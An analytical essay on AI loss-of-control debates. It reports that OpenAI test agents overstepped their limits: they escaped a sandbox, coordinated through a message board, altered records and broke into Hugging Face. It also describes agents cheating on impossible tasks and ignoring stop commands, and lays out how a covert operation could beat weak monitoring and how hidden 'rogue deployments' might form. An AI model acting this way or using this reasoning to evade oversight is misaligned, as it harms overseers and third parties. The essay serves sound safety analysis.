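Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a hidden operation takes 20 steps, and the agent can retry each step until it works. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt has a probability *d* of alerting someone who then ends the operation. The agent gets through one step without being stopped with probability

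*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

and through all 20 with that number raised to the power of 20.

| Chance that a failed attempt alerts someone | Agent that succeeds on 50% of attempts | Agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% | 34% |
| 5% | 38% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% | 98% |

Without retries, the weaker agent would have about a one-in-a-million chance of success. With retries and careless monitoring, it usually succeeds. It does slightly better against 5 percent detection than the much stronger agent does against 50 percent. Real steps are not independent, and a single alert does not always end an operation, but an agent's ability to carry out a hidden operation still depends on who is watching and how closely.

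### How much work agents can finish

The February judgement relied on agents failing at long tasks, and this part of it has aged fastest. The usual measure comes from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task on which it succeeds half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR gives models tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results:

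P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. That probability is one half when *t* equals *h*.

Bengio and colleagues gave a doubling time of seven months since 2019. The UN panel's preliminary report in July put the doubling time for the complexity of AI tasks at four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. At those rates, feasible tasks would become 3.3 to 8 times as long in the twelve months after the February report's evidence cutoff, so statements about what agents cannot finish would go out of date within months.

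The measurements are rough at the top end. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." One difficulty is finding enough hard tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, but only to 31. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6.

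A long horizon also does not carry over to every kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly software and research. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of the models' poor vision. It estimated one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Succeeding half the time is also not the same as being reliable. If *β* is 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would, on this curve, succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about three hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. The 99 percent figure extrapolates the curve too far to be trusted, but it shows why a model with a long horizon can still fail often on short tasks.

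The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

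In October 2025 a sceptic could fairly have said that agents were nearly useless for real freelance jobs. Thirteen months later the best agent completed about two in five to a professional standard. The index is good evidence that agents can do some long, varied work. It provides little evidence about whether they could resist people trying to stop them, because each project came with a clear brief and did not require hiding anything from the client.

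Developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the most relevant ones here cover hacking. OpenAI's safety framework calls a model's cyber capability "critical" if, among other things, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. After the July incident, safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had crossed that threshold, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI told Fortune that it was conducting a thorough review. One successful attack does not show that the models can break into many such systems, but it makes it hard to deny the capability altogether.

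Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that an AI company already runs itself.

Outsiders also learn about the most capable systems late. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in an interview after the incident that the developer of the best model then available to the public had been using it internally since February, about six months earlier. In November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their strongest unreleased models were unsafe to release. The claim that current systems lack the capability is therefore ambiguous, because the systems that matter most may be ones that only their developers have tested.

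### Assigned goals and evolved drives

A system able to take control might never try to. This is a point about propensity, but it often appears alongside arguments about capability because it supports the same reassuring conclusion.

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, responds to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition between AI systems will work like natural selection and produce selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich answer that animals have drives for survival and dominance because ancestors with those drives left more offspring, whereas AI systems get their goals from people, who also decide which systems to keep. They think a better comparison is domestication, in which breeders kept the docile animals and, over many generations, turned wolves into dogs. Even a fiercely competitive market might favour obedient systems if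 customers pay for obedience.

They make one exception, for AI systems that "went feral" and copied themselves without human supervision. Natural selection would apply to such systems in full, and the result could be very dangerous.

The argument is persuasive against the idea that intelligence brings a desire for power, but less reassuring about goals that people assign. A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but a developer using reinforcement learning selects for a score, which can differ greatly from what people wanted, as the boat-racing agent showed. Patel, previously sceptical of stories about misaligned AI, made a related point about the July incident. Committing a crime to pass a test looks absurd to a person, but training had repeatedly rewarded these systems for passing tests, and sometimes for cheating at them.

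An assigned goal can also lead to some of the behaviour that Boudry and Friederich associate with evolution. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the outside investigation of the incident by METR and Redwood Research, told Patel that the agents gathered resources useful for many of their projects. These resources helped with the test, so explaining the behaviour doesn't require an inborn drive.

Patel also raised a possibility close to the feral exception. The world has many poorly secured computers, and AI systems able to spread across them would outlast those that could not. He said he had only just started thinking about this, and it remains speculation. But it shows that the domestication argument works only as long as AI systems cannot keep themselves running without people, which is a claim about their capabilities.

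### Chimpanzees and scheming

Much of the earlier evidence about deception and evasion came from experiments in which researchers placed models in invented situations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, examines how much those experiments showed. It compares research on "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

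Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted what Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been giving cues without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange. Researchers had collected the striking moments without asking how often they would occur by chance.

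Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdote. In one famous story, GPT-4 hires a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretends to be blind so that the worker will solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

Some studies of dangerous behaviour also lack controls. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, then treated the wrong answers as a warning that models may hide their abilities. The result is equally consistent with models following instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as "hacks", though they might simply have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues do accept its finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games.

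Sceptics also argue that a sinister story can make an ordinary result look alarming. If a model is told both to finish a set of problems and to shut down, and it sometimes continues with the problems, it may seem to be resisting shutdown. The same inconsistency would not seem dangerous if the conflicting instructions were about which dessert to recommend. A well-known experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee had a related weakness, because its designers had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

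The final criticism is that researchers read too much into some results. Models can sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and some researchers describe this as models knowing when they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to a network that sorts indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. This is a fair point about self-knowledge, but it matters less for safety testing, because a test can give misleading results even if the system has no self-knowledge.

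These criticisms are mostly about propensity. Summerfield and colleagues object to overconfidence in either direction, and they say explicitly that they are not calling scheming impossible or even unlikely in future models. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that AI systems cannot deceive or evade people has misread it.

The July 2026 incident weakened the complaint that the evidence comes from contrived stories, since agents attacked real companies. The complaint about experimental controls still applies, even to that incident. Patel suggested that the hacking task might have primed the agents to hack. Cotra thought it mattered more that the task was impossible, and cited an OpenAI report that an agent had also broken out of containment on an impossible biology task. Settling the question would require varying the task and the setting separately, which the investigators could not do because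 OpenAI had shut down the main model involved.

In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom quotes an expert named Buckley, who told Live Science that the models "didn't develop their own agenda" and that calling them rogue risks assigning them motives without evidence. Some readers of Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, were blunter and told him that a system without intentions is nothing to worry about. Newton replied that a company with an intruder in its servers will not much care whether the intruder is sentient. His reply is compatible with Buckley's caution about how to explain the behaviour, because the damage does not depend on the explanation.

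### A forecast of hidden agents

In August 2026 Cotra forecast that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden "rogue deployment" inside an AI company. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running on the company's own computers that no person started and no monitor watches. If she is right, even the cautious version of the second position will soon stop being true.

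In the scenario Cotra described to Patel, agents with an impossible task and a limited budget would benefit from helpers that have no budget limit and work only on finding ways to cheat. If the agents gained an ordinary employee's access, they could start those helpers themselves and switch off the monitoring. Cotra believes the agents she studied lacked the necessary permissions during the week the investigation covered, but would probably have tried this if they had found an easy way.

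The hidden group could then grow by recruiting new models, which developers train every few weeks. It could send each one instructions for joining, or tamper with its training data. Meanwhile, staff would be handing more research and checking to AI systems, some of them under the group's influence. Cotra thinks the group could take over the company, and eventually much more, as governments and armies come to depend on the company's models.

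Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the first step. She did not predict a takeover by February 2027, or even that a hidden deployment would actually exist by then. She also said the forecast holds unless companies dramatically improve their security.

Her main reason is that the extra capability required may be small. The July agents had already coordinated with each other and tried to alter records of their own actions. Reading staff messages for signs of suspicion, or agreeing to draw less attention, does not look much harder. Patel thought they might already have been capable of a lasting deployment, citing Hugging Face's finding that they had built a self-restarting fleet across 11 machines.

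One objection comes from Cotra's own evidence. The agents she studied barely considered people, which she called one of the most comforting facts about the incident. Hiding from software that marks a test is different from hiding for months from curious engineers. She replies that the same models give people relationship advice, so they can model human reactions well enough when something prompts them to. She thinks they might have put the same effort into fooling humans if they had read that humans would check their work. That is a plausible guess, but nobody can now rerun the main model to test it.

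A second difficulty is that the forecast depends partly on company security, which outsiders cannot see. Cotra said that she lacked the expertise and visibility to answer fully. In the invented figures for a 20-step operation, cutting the chance of detection from 50 percent to 5 percent raised the weaker agent's chance of success from almost zero to more than one in three. A forecaster who does not know a company's chance of detection cannot be very confident about the result.

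The later steps also depend on people no longer looking closely. Google DeepMind's figure of 88 percent suggests that, in at least one leading company, people were still involved in most code changes in October. Cotra expects delegation to increase. She also doubts that human involvement would be enough to expose a hidden group, because ordinary agents make so many odd mistakes that sabotage could pass for sloppiness. Her team relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts of the incident, and she admitted that they had no protection if it had lied.

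Other critics object to the vocabulary of swarms, loyalty and sacrifice. Cotra defends it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which is to describe a system as having goals whenever that helps to predict what it does. People do this with companies when they say that Microsoft wants a larger market share. She also warns against assuming that an AI agent wants what a person would want, and compares the difference to that between people and ants. The intentional stance justifies talk of motives only if it leads to successful predictions, and Cotra's forecast is hard to check. A failed attempt at a hidden deployment might become public, but outsiders would not see a successful one, so a winter with no reported attempts would be only weak evidence that she was wrong.

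## The case that these harms are ordinary engineering failures

Cotra's forecast of hidden agents holds only if AI companies do not dramatically improve their security. A third group of critics thinks this condition matters more than anything about the agents. They accept that current systems can break into servers and destroy data, but blame the damage on human decisions about access, testing and supervision. They think companies could prevent such damage with practices that other industries have used for decades.

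### Access, testing and supervision

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who now works at the AI Now Institute, said that OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that "could have perfectly prevented" the break-in at Hugging Face. In the same interview, which the institute published, she said that talk of autonomous models benefits OpenAI because it excuses the company from responsibility and makes its products look unstoppable.

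Other specialists have named specific gaps. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, suggests that OpenAI should have "air gapped" the test, which means running it on machines with no connection to the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI had only now added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions. Monitoring that judges each step separately can miss a great deal, because saving a note or fetching a file looks harmless by itself.

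*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois. He said OpenAI had relied on a single assessment of the model's intent at the start of the test, although new risks can arise during a long task. Alabi would repeat the assessment whenever the agent gained a new ability. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack, a technology news site, that the agents did not need one of the services they could reach from inside the sandbox.

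OpenAI maintains in its technical report that it ran such tests in a secure environment. Saxe's description of the testing as "totally normal" is a weak defence, because he also thinks models have become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. If so, normal practice at AI companies had fallen behind what those models required, even if people in other fields knew better.

Ciaran Martin told Scientific American that commentators were lumping together different failures when they discussed the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and the UK AI Security Institute had allowed internet access on purpose. Martin said the incidents had a lack of monitoring in common. The institute's general monitoring did pick up unusual network traffic, but the institute had nothing designed to watch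 the agents themselves in real time. Martin is wary of passing a new law after every incident. He would start with better monitoring and clearer civil liability, since people create agents and give them their tasks.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, sees an old problem, reward hacking, in a new setting. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told the magazine. Developers built agents to find weaknesses in software and put those agents in flawed or deliberately permissive environments.

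This explains why the agents hacked, but not why they hacked another company. OpenAI may have been careless, but it did not ask them to do that, and Hobbhahn said it was clearly not an acceptable way to complete OpenAI's task. In the UK tests, some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended. Hobbhahn also pointed out that AI companies have not managed to get rid of this behaviour, despite multibillion-dollar incentives to do so.

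### The word "rogue"

Some of this disagreement is over the meaning of "rogue" and could persist even if both sides agreed on every fact of the case. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent had not gone rogue, because it did what it was asked, though it cheated to do it. Hobbhahn was willing to call behaviour "rogue" if it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model had developed malicious goals.

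Those who object most strongly to the word "rogue" worry about blame. Eryk Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, prefers "off leash". He points out that OpenAI switched off the model's safeguards, gave it many tasks that no model had ever solved, and left it an indirect route to the internet. He fears that people overlook these human decisions once they start talking about a machine's intentions.

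Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, makes the same complaint about Patel, who described the agents as a civilisation engaged in a conspiracy. Olson argues that words like "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience and distract from OpenAI's own failures. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism but still finds the incidents worrying.

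David Krueger, the founder of Evitable, uses the word "rogue" deliberately in *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), which he wrote four months before the public heard about the Hugging Face incident. He cites an agent that deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk and ignored her repeated commands to stop. "Off leash" describes this case less well, because the director was watching and objected. An engineer would reply that a stop command should never depend on the agent obeying it, and that the director needed a switch to cut off the agent's access to her mailbox.

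### Limiting what a component can affect

In safety engineering, a designer who limits what a component can affect does not need to predict everything it will do. A bank relies on this general principle when it requires two signatures on a large payment. Similarly, a fuse cuts off excess current no matter which appliance caused it.

Engineers can apply the principle to agents through fairly familiar safeguards. Under "least privilege", an agent that summarises invoices can read them but cannot make payments. A fail-safe returns the system to a safe state after a malfunction, and a circuit breaker stops it when a measurement crosses a threshold. Designers can also make actions reversible, for instance by sending deleted files to a bin that the agent cannot empty.

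The designer still has to know which outcomes to prevent, but listing outcomes is usually easier than listing causes. An agent may have trillions of routes through a task, yet a company can fit the main ways it could be harmed on a single page: the agent could send money out, leak data, delete files or attack someone else's system. The designer also has to build limits that hold, which is the hard part.

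Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, extended this way of thinking from machines to whole organisations. Her method, STAMP, treats an accident as a failure of control, even when no part has broken. Each controller, whether a person, a program or a regulator, takes actions, receives feedback and has a model of what it controls. Accidents happen when the feedback is missing or the model is wrong. In a related technique, STPA, analysts go through the control actions one at a time and work out what would happen if each were missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon.

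*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies both to AI, to help the people running these systems find causes of trouble. In these terms, the missing monitoring that Martin complains about is missing feedback, and a company that wrongly believes its sandbox is sealed has a false picture of what it controls. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that builds on Leveson's work, describes loss of control as a process that often has no single decisive moment. It advises analysts to look for causes further up the chain than the deployed system. By this standard, an investigation has stopped too early if it ends with "the model misbehaved" or "an engineer left a connection open".

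### AI as normal technology

The fullest statement of this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

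Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They think AI becomes dangerous if those capabilities turn into power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, and that people can prevent this. They do not want a person to approve every action, because the reviewer would end up approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win. They favour audits, monitoring and the limits engineers usually place on systems.

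Narayanan and Kapoor gave two reasons to expect companies to impose such limits, while leaving regulation to fill the gaps. The first was that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cited self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which had worse safety practices. The second was that organisations adopt technology in stages. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They also called deception "a mere engineering problem", although an important one.

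The July incident was a problem for both arguments, because a leading company had neglected precautions and the harm occurred during testing, when bad behaviour should come to light safely. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast capabilities could improve in a particular field such as cybersecurity.

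They still see the incidents as mainly a security problem, and agree with Khlaaf that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But they do not think 30-year-old security methods are enough for agents that keep getting more capable. They say controlling such agents is "not a solved problem", and call for new research, tools that apply existing research, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They would spend extra money on controlling agents before alignment, because they think it would achieve more there.

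Kapoor and Narayanan are less confident than they were in 2025. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong", and they have moved slightly towards that view.

They say they were also right to predict that dangerous behaviour would become visible while it was still far from causing serious harm. The agents of 2026 were bad at hiding what they had done, but as with Cotra's hidden deployments, the public hears only about the agents that somebody noticed.

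### Measuring reliability

If agents are ordinary technology, engineers should be able to measure how dependable they are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures for this, grouped under four headings and based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car-making.

| Property | Question | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Variation in success, choice of actions, order of actions and cost |
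| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Success when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence reveal when it will fail? | Three comparisons of stated confidence with actual success |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks set rules, and how severe the violations are |

Average success, the usual measure, hides most of this. To score consistency of outcome, they run each task several times, find the share *p* of runs that succeed, and calculate

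(2*p* − 1)²

before averaging over all tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed 60 percent of the time. The first always solves the same six tasks in ten and always fails the other four, so it scores a perfect 1. The second has a 60 percent chance on every task and scores 0.04. Users of the first agent can learn which jobs to give it. Users of the second have to check everything.

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violations are, and subtracts the result from 1:

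Safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a serious violation in 1 percent, though a bank would not consider them equal. Because averages can hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate requirement.

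The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first had 165 tasks involving web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The second had 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, after the researchers removed 24 that contained errors. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of the instructions, and made the agents' tools fail at random.

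Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, even though the models became much more accurate. It improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on more open-ended ones. Agents often failed at something they had done successfully on an earlier run. Surprisingly, they handled broken tools well but could fail after a harmless rewording. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

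Safety improved in the newest models, which broke far fewer rules. Serious violations were rare, and the most common fault was a wrong charge or refund. The models' stated confidence was also closer to their average success rate. On the open-ended tasks, however, they got no better at telling their successes from their failures.

The team used only two sets of tasks and relied on another AI model to judge the violations, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, the results support the view that much of the trouble with agents is that they aren't dependable enough. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies should demand more dependability as they give agents more autonomy. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it works on its own.

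However, the measures do little to explain the Hugging Face case, in which hundreds of agents pursued the same unwanted result with great persistence. Better consistency would not have helped. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its users do not share.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Even good engineering may not prevent accidents in some systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow reached this conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Other instruments made the reactor's cooling system appear too full, so the operators cut back the emergency water. Each fault was manageable by itself, but nobody had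 foreseen the combination or understood it in time.

Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. "Interactive complexity" means that parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor immediately understand. "Tight coupling" means that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving no time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems with both properties, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because they can also interact with other parts.

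Berkeley researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous, complicated systems with very few disasters, such as air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. These "high-reliability organisations" put safety before output, trained constantly, had people check each other's work and let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. They also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. In a much-repeated story, a seaman on a carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. His officers diverted aircraft already in the air to land elsewhere until someone found the tool, and commended him the next day.

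The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls behind an apparently excellent safety record and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

Agents that share servers and messages and act within seconds look both complex and tightly coupled, but people draw opposite conclusions from that. Nageswaran, in *AI does not know what it doesn't know*, sees it as a reason for great caution. He cites an experiment in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had real email accounts and wide permissions. They documented 11 successes, which nobody had predicted, and Nageswaran concludes that nobody can list such failures in advance. Because the researchers were trying to make the agents fail, the experiment is better evidence about attacks than about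 accidents.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) draws on Perrow to argue that people should expect such incidents and even welcome them. Its precedent is the Morris worm of 1988, a student's program for gauging the size of the early internet, which spread out of control and disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The shock led to the first organised computer emergency response team. But the essay acknowledges that a working international network of such teams took most of two decades to build, and that Perrow himself wanted society to redesign or abandon some technologies. The argument for welcoming accidents also depends on the first one being small.

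Perrow's work can also support the engineering view, because he considered only some accidents "normal" in his sense and attributed most to simpler causes, such as a faulty part or a careless manager. A test that nobody was monitoring looks like one of those simpler causes. Complexity and coupling also depend partly on design. A company can stop its agents from sharing a server, or make an agent wait an hour before it deletes anything. These restrictions would make agents less useful, though, because much of their value comes from their speed and connections.

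AI companies may find it harder to follow high-reliability theory than an aircraft carrier's crew does. The crew repeats the same operations for years and isn't racing a competitor to release something better. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* argues that investors have paid for rapid progress, so a company that slows down looks imprudent and its containment lags behind its models. If that is right, known practice could prevent many of these harms, but companies will keep skipping it unless someone forces them to follow it.

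### A component that looks for gaps

A deeper objection to treating agents as ordinary components is that an agent blocked by a safeguard may search for a way around it. A stuck valve does not do this, and neither do worn aircraft parts or bad weather, which is partly why aviation regulators can aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

Suppose that someone leaves a fire door open on one night in a hundred, at random. A fire that breaks out one night has a 1 percent chance of finding it open. A burglar who tries the handle every night for a year has a chance of

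1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 97%

A barrier with a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing on each attempt is reassuring only against something that does not keep trying. Agents also improve from one model to the next, so a barrier that held last year may not hold now.

Engineers answer that computer security has always dealt with opponents who look for gaps, including dishonest employees. Like Shah and colleagues, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, would treat AI systems with access to sensitive data as potential insiders, according to The New Indian Express' *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*. He wants the access controls, logs and tests to be independent of the model. The same article reports that India's national agency for cyber incidents now asks developers to isolate tests from other networks, use fake targets and passwords, stop a run automatically if an agent touches an outsider's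 system, and notify any victims. Developers can take these measures without predicting what route an agent will take.

The comparison with employees has limits. A dishonest clerk fears prison, gets tired and cannot work as a thousand copies. Copies of an AI system also may not check one another as a carrier's crew does. Salvaggio observes that a thousand agents running on one model have a thousand chances to catch a mistake, but could also all make the same one. A monitor built on that model could miss it too.

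Security engineers also do not promise to keep every intruder out. They aim to make break-ins slow, detectable and survivable, which is more modest than Khlaaf's perfect prevention. The engineering case is most convincing for tests, where a developer can cut the connections and still learn what it wanted to know. A customer's agent is useful only if it can reach email, files and other companies' websites, so its designer has to allow some connections and decide which ones to monitor.

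## Whether the agent incidents of 2026 could have been foreseen

To decide which connections to monitor, a designer needs some idea of what agents might do with them. Several organisations have now published long accounts of what their agents did in 2026, what staff had expected, and which warning signs staff missed.

As the boat race showed, people can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing the particular case. For agents, the kind of failure might be cheating on a test by going outside the area they are allowed to use. The particular case includes the form the failure takes (what the agents do and to whom), its scale and its date.

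### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on these tasks in July 2026. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it applies to customers' models. It expected each agent to work alone, in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet.

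Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. About 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

Agents had started leaving their permitted area two months earlier, during training. The table compares their actions, as OpenAI reconstructed them in its August technical report, with what OpenAI staff saw or did at the time.

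| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent tried to reach the internet and failed | No reaction on record |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another | No reaction on record |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet and set up material on Hugging Face's site | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
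| 26–27 June | Agents took control of an internal service | A security alert led responders to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy activity by the agents caused an outage | Responders found the takeover, closed the routes they knew of and rebuilt the service |
| 7–8 July | Agents got back onto the internet | OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
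| 19–20 July | Agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters | An alert led staff to the agents and, a day later, to the link with Hugging Face |

The first agent in the table had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but OpenAI had cut it off from the internet without realising that this made the task impossible. Four days later, another agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, and left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which eventually formed a message board.

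By 26 May, agents stuck on impossible tasks had a way to communicate, had reached the internet and had used other people's credentials on Hugging Face. OpenAI's logs thus contained a small version of the July attack 46 days before it happened, although OpenAI has found no evidence that the two episodes were connected.

OpenAI put this sequence together afterwards, by searching millions of past runs for behaviour it had by then learned to recognise, so it looks more obvious in a table than it would have at the time. OpenAI's account describes only three occasions before the attack when staff saw part of what was happening.

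The first was in late May, when one team saw an agent use the message board. But the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the board or what it meant.

On 27 June the responders found the message board and saw that agents were also using the same service to move around the network. OpenAI had told each agent to attack one assigned program, alone, so a message board between them meant that their isolation had already failed. The responders could still understandably have decided that the run need not stop, because the alarm had gone off over software behaving like an intruder, and that software turned out to be agents that OpenAI had told to hack.

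After the outage on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They repaired the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker. These steps addressed the flaw but not the agents' tendency to look for flaws, and the same research model went back to the same set of tasks. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

Senator Josh Hawley later called the decision to continue testing "reckless", according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a timeline by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that regards loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem. The engineering critics also have a strong case here. By 7 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over part of its research environment, which was good reason to expect another attempt, even without any theory about AI. But nothing the July responders are known to have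 found suggested that the target would be Hugging Face, or that hundreds of agents would attack it together.

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

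In under 13 hours, agents went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data.

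An alert on 19 July finally exposed the agents. It concerned a separate break-in, to OpenAI's own systems, where Axios reports that agents were able to read 956 stored secrets. While investigating, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies realised that they were probably looking for the same intruder.

### The tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On those figures, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a solved one.

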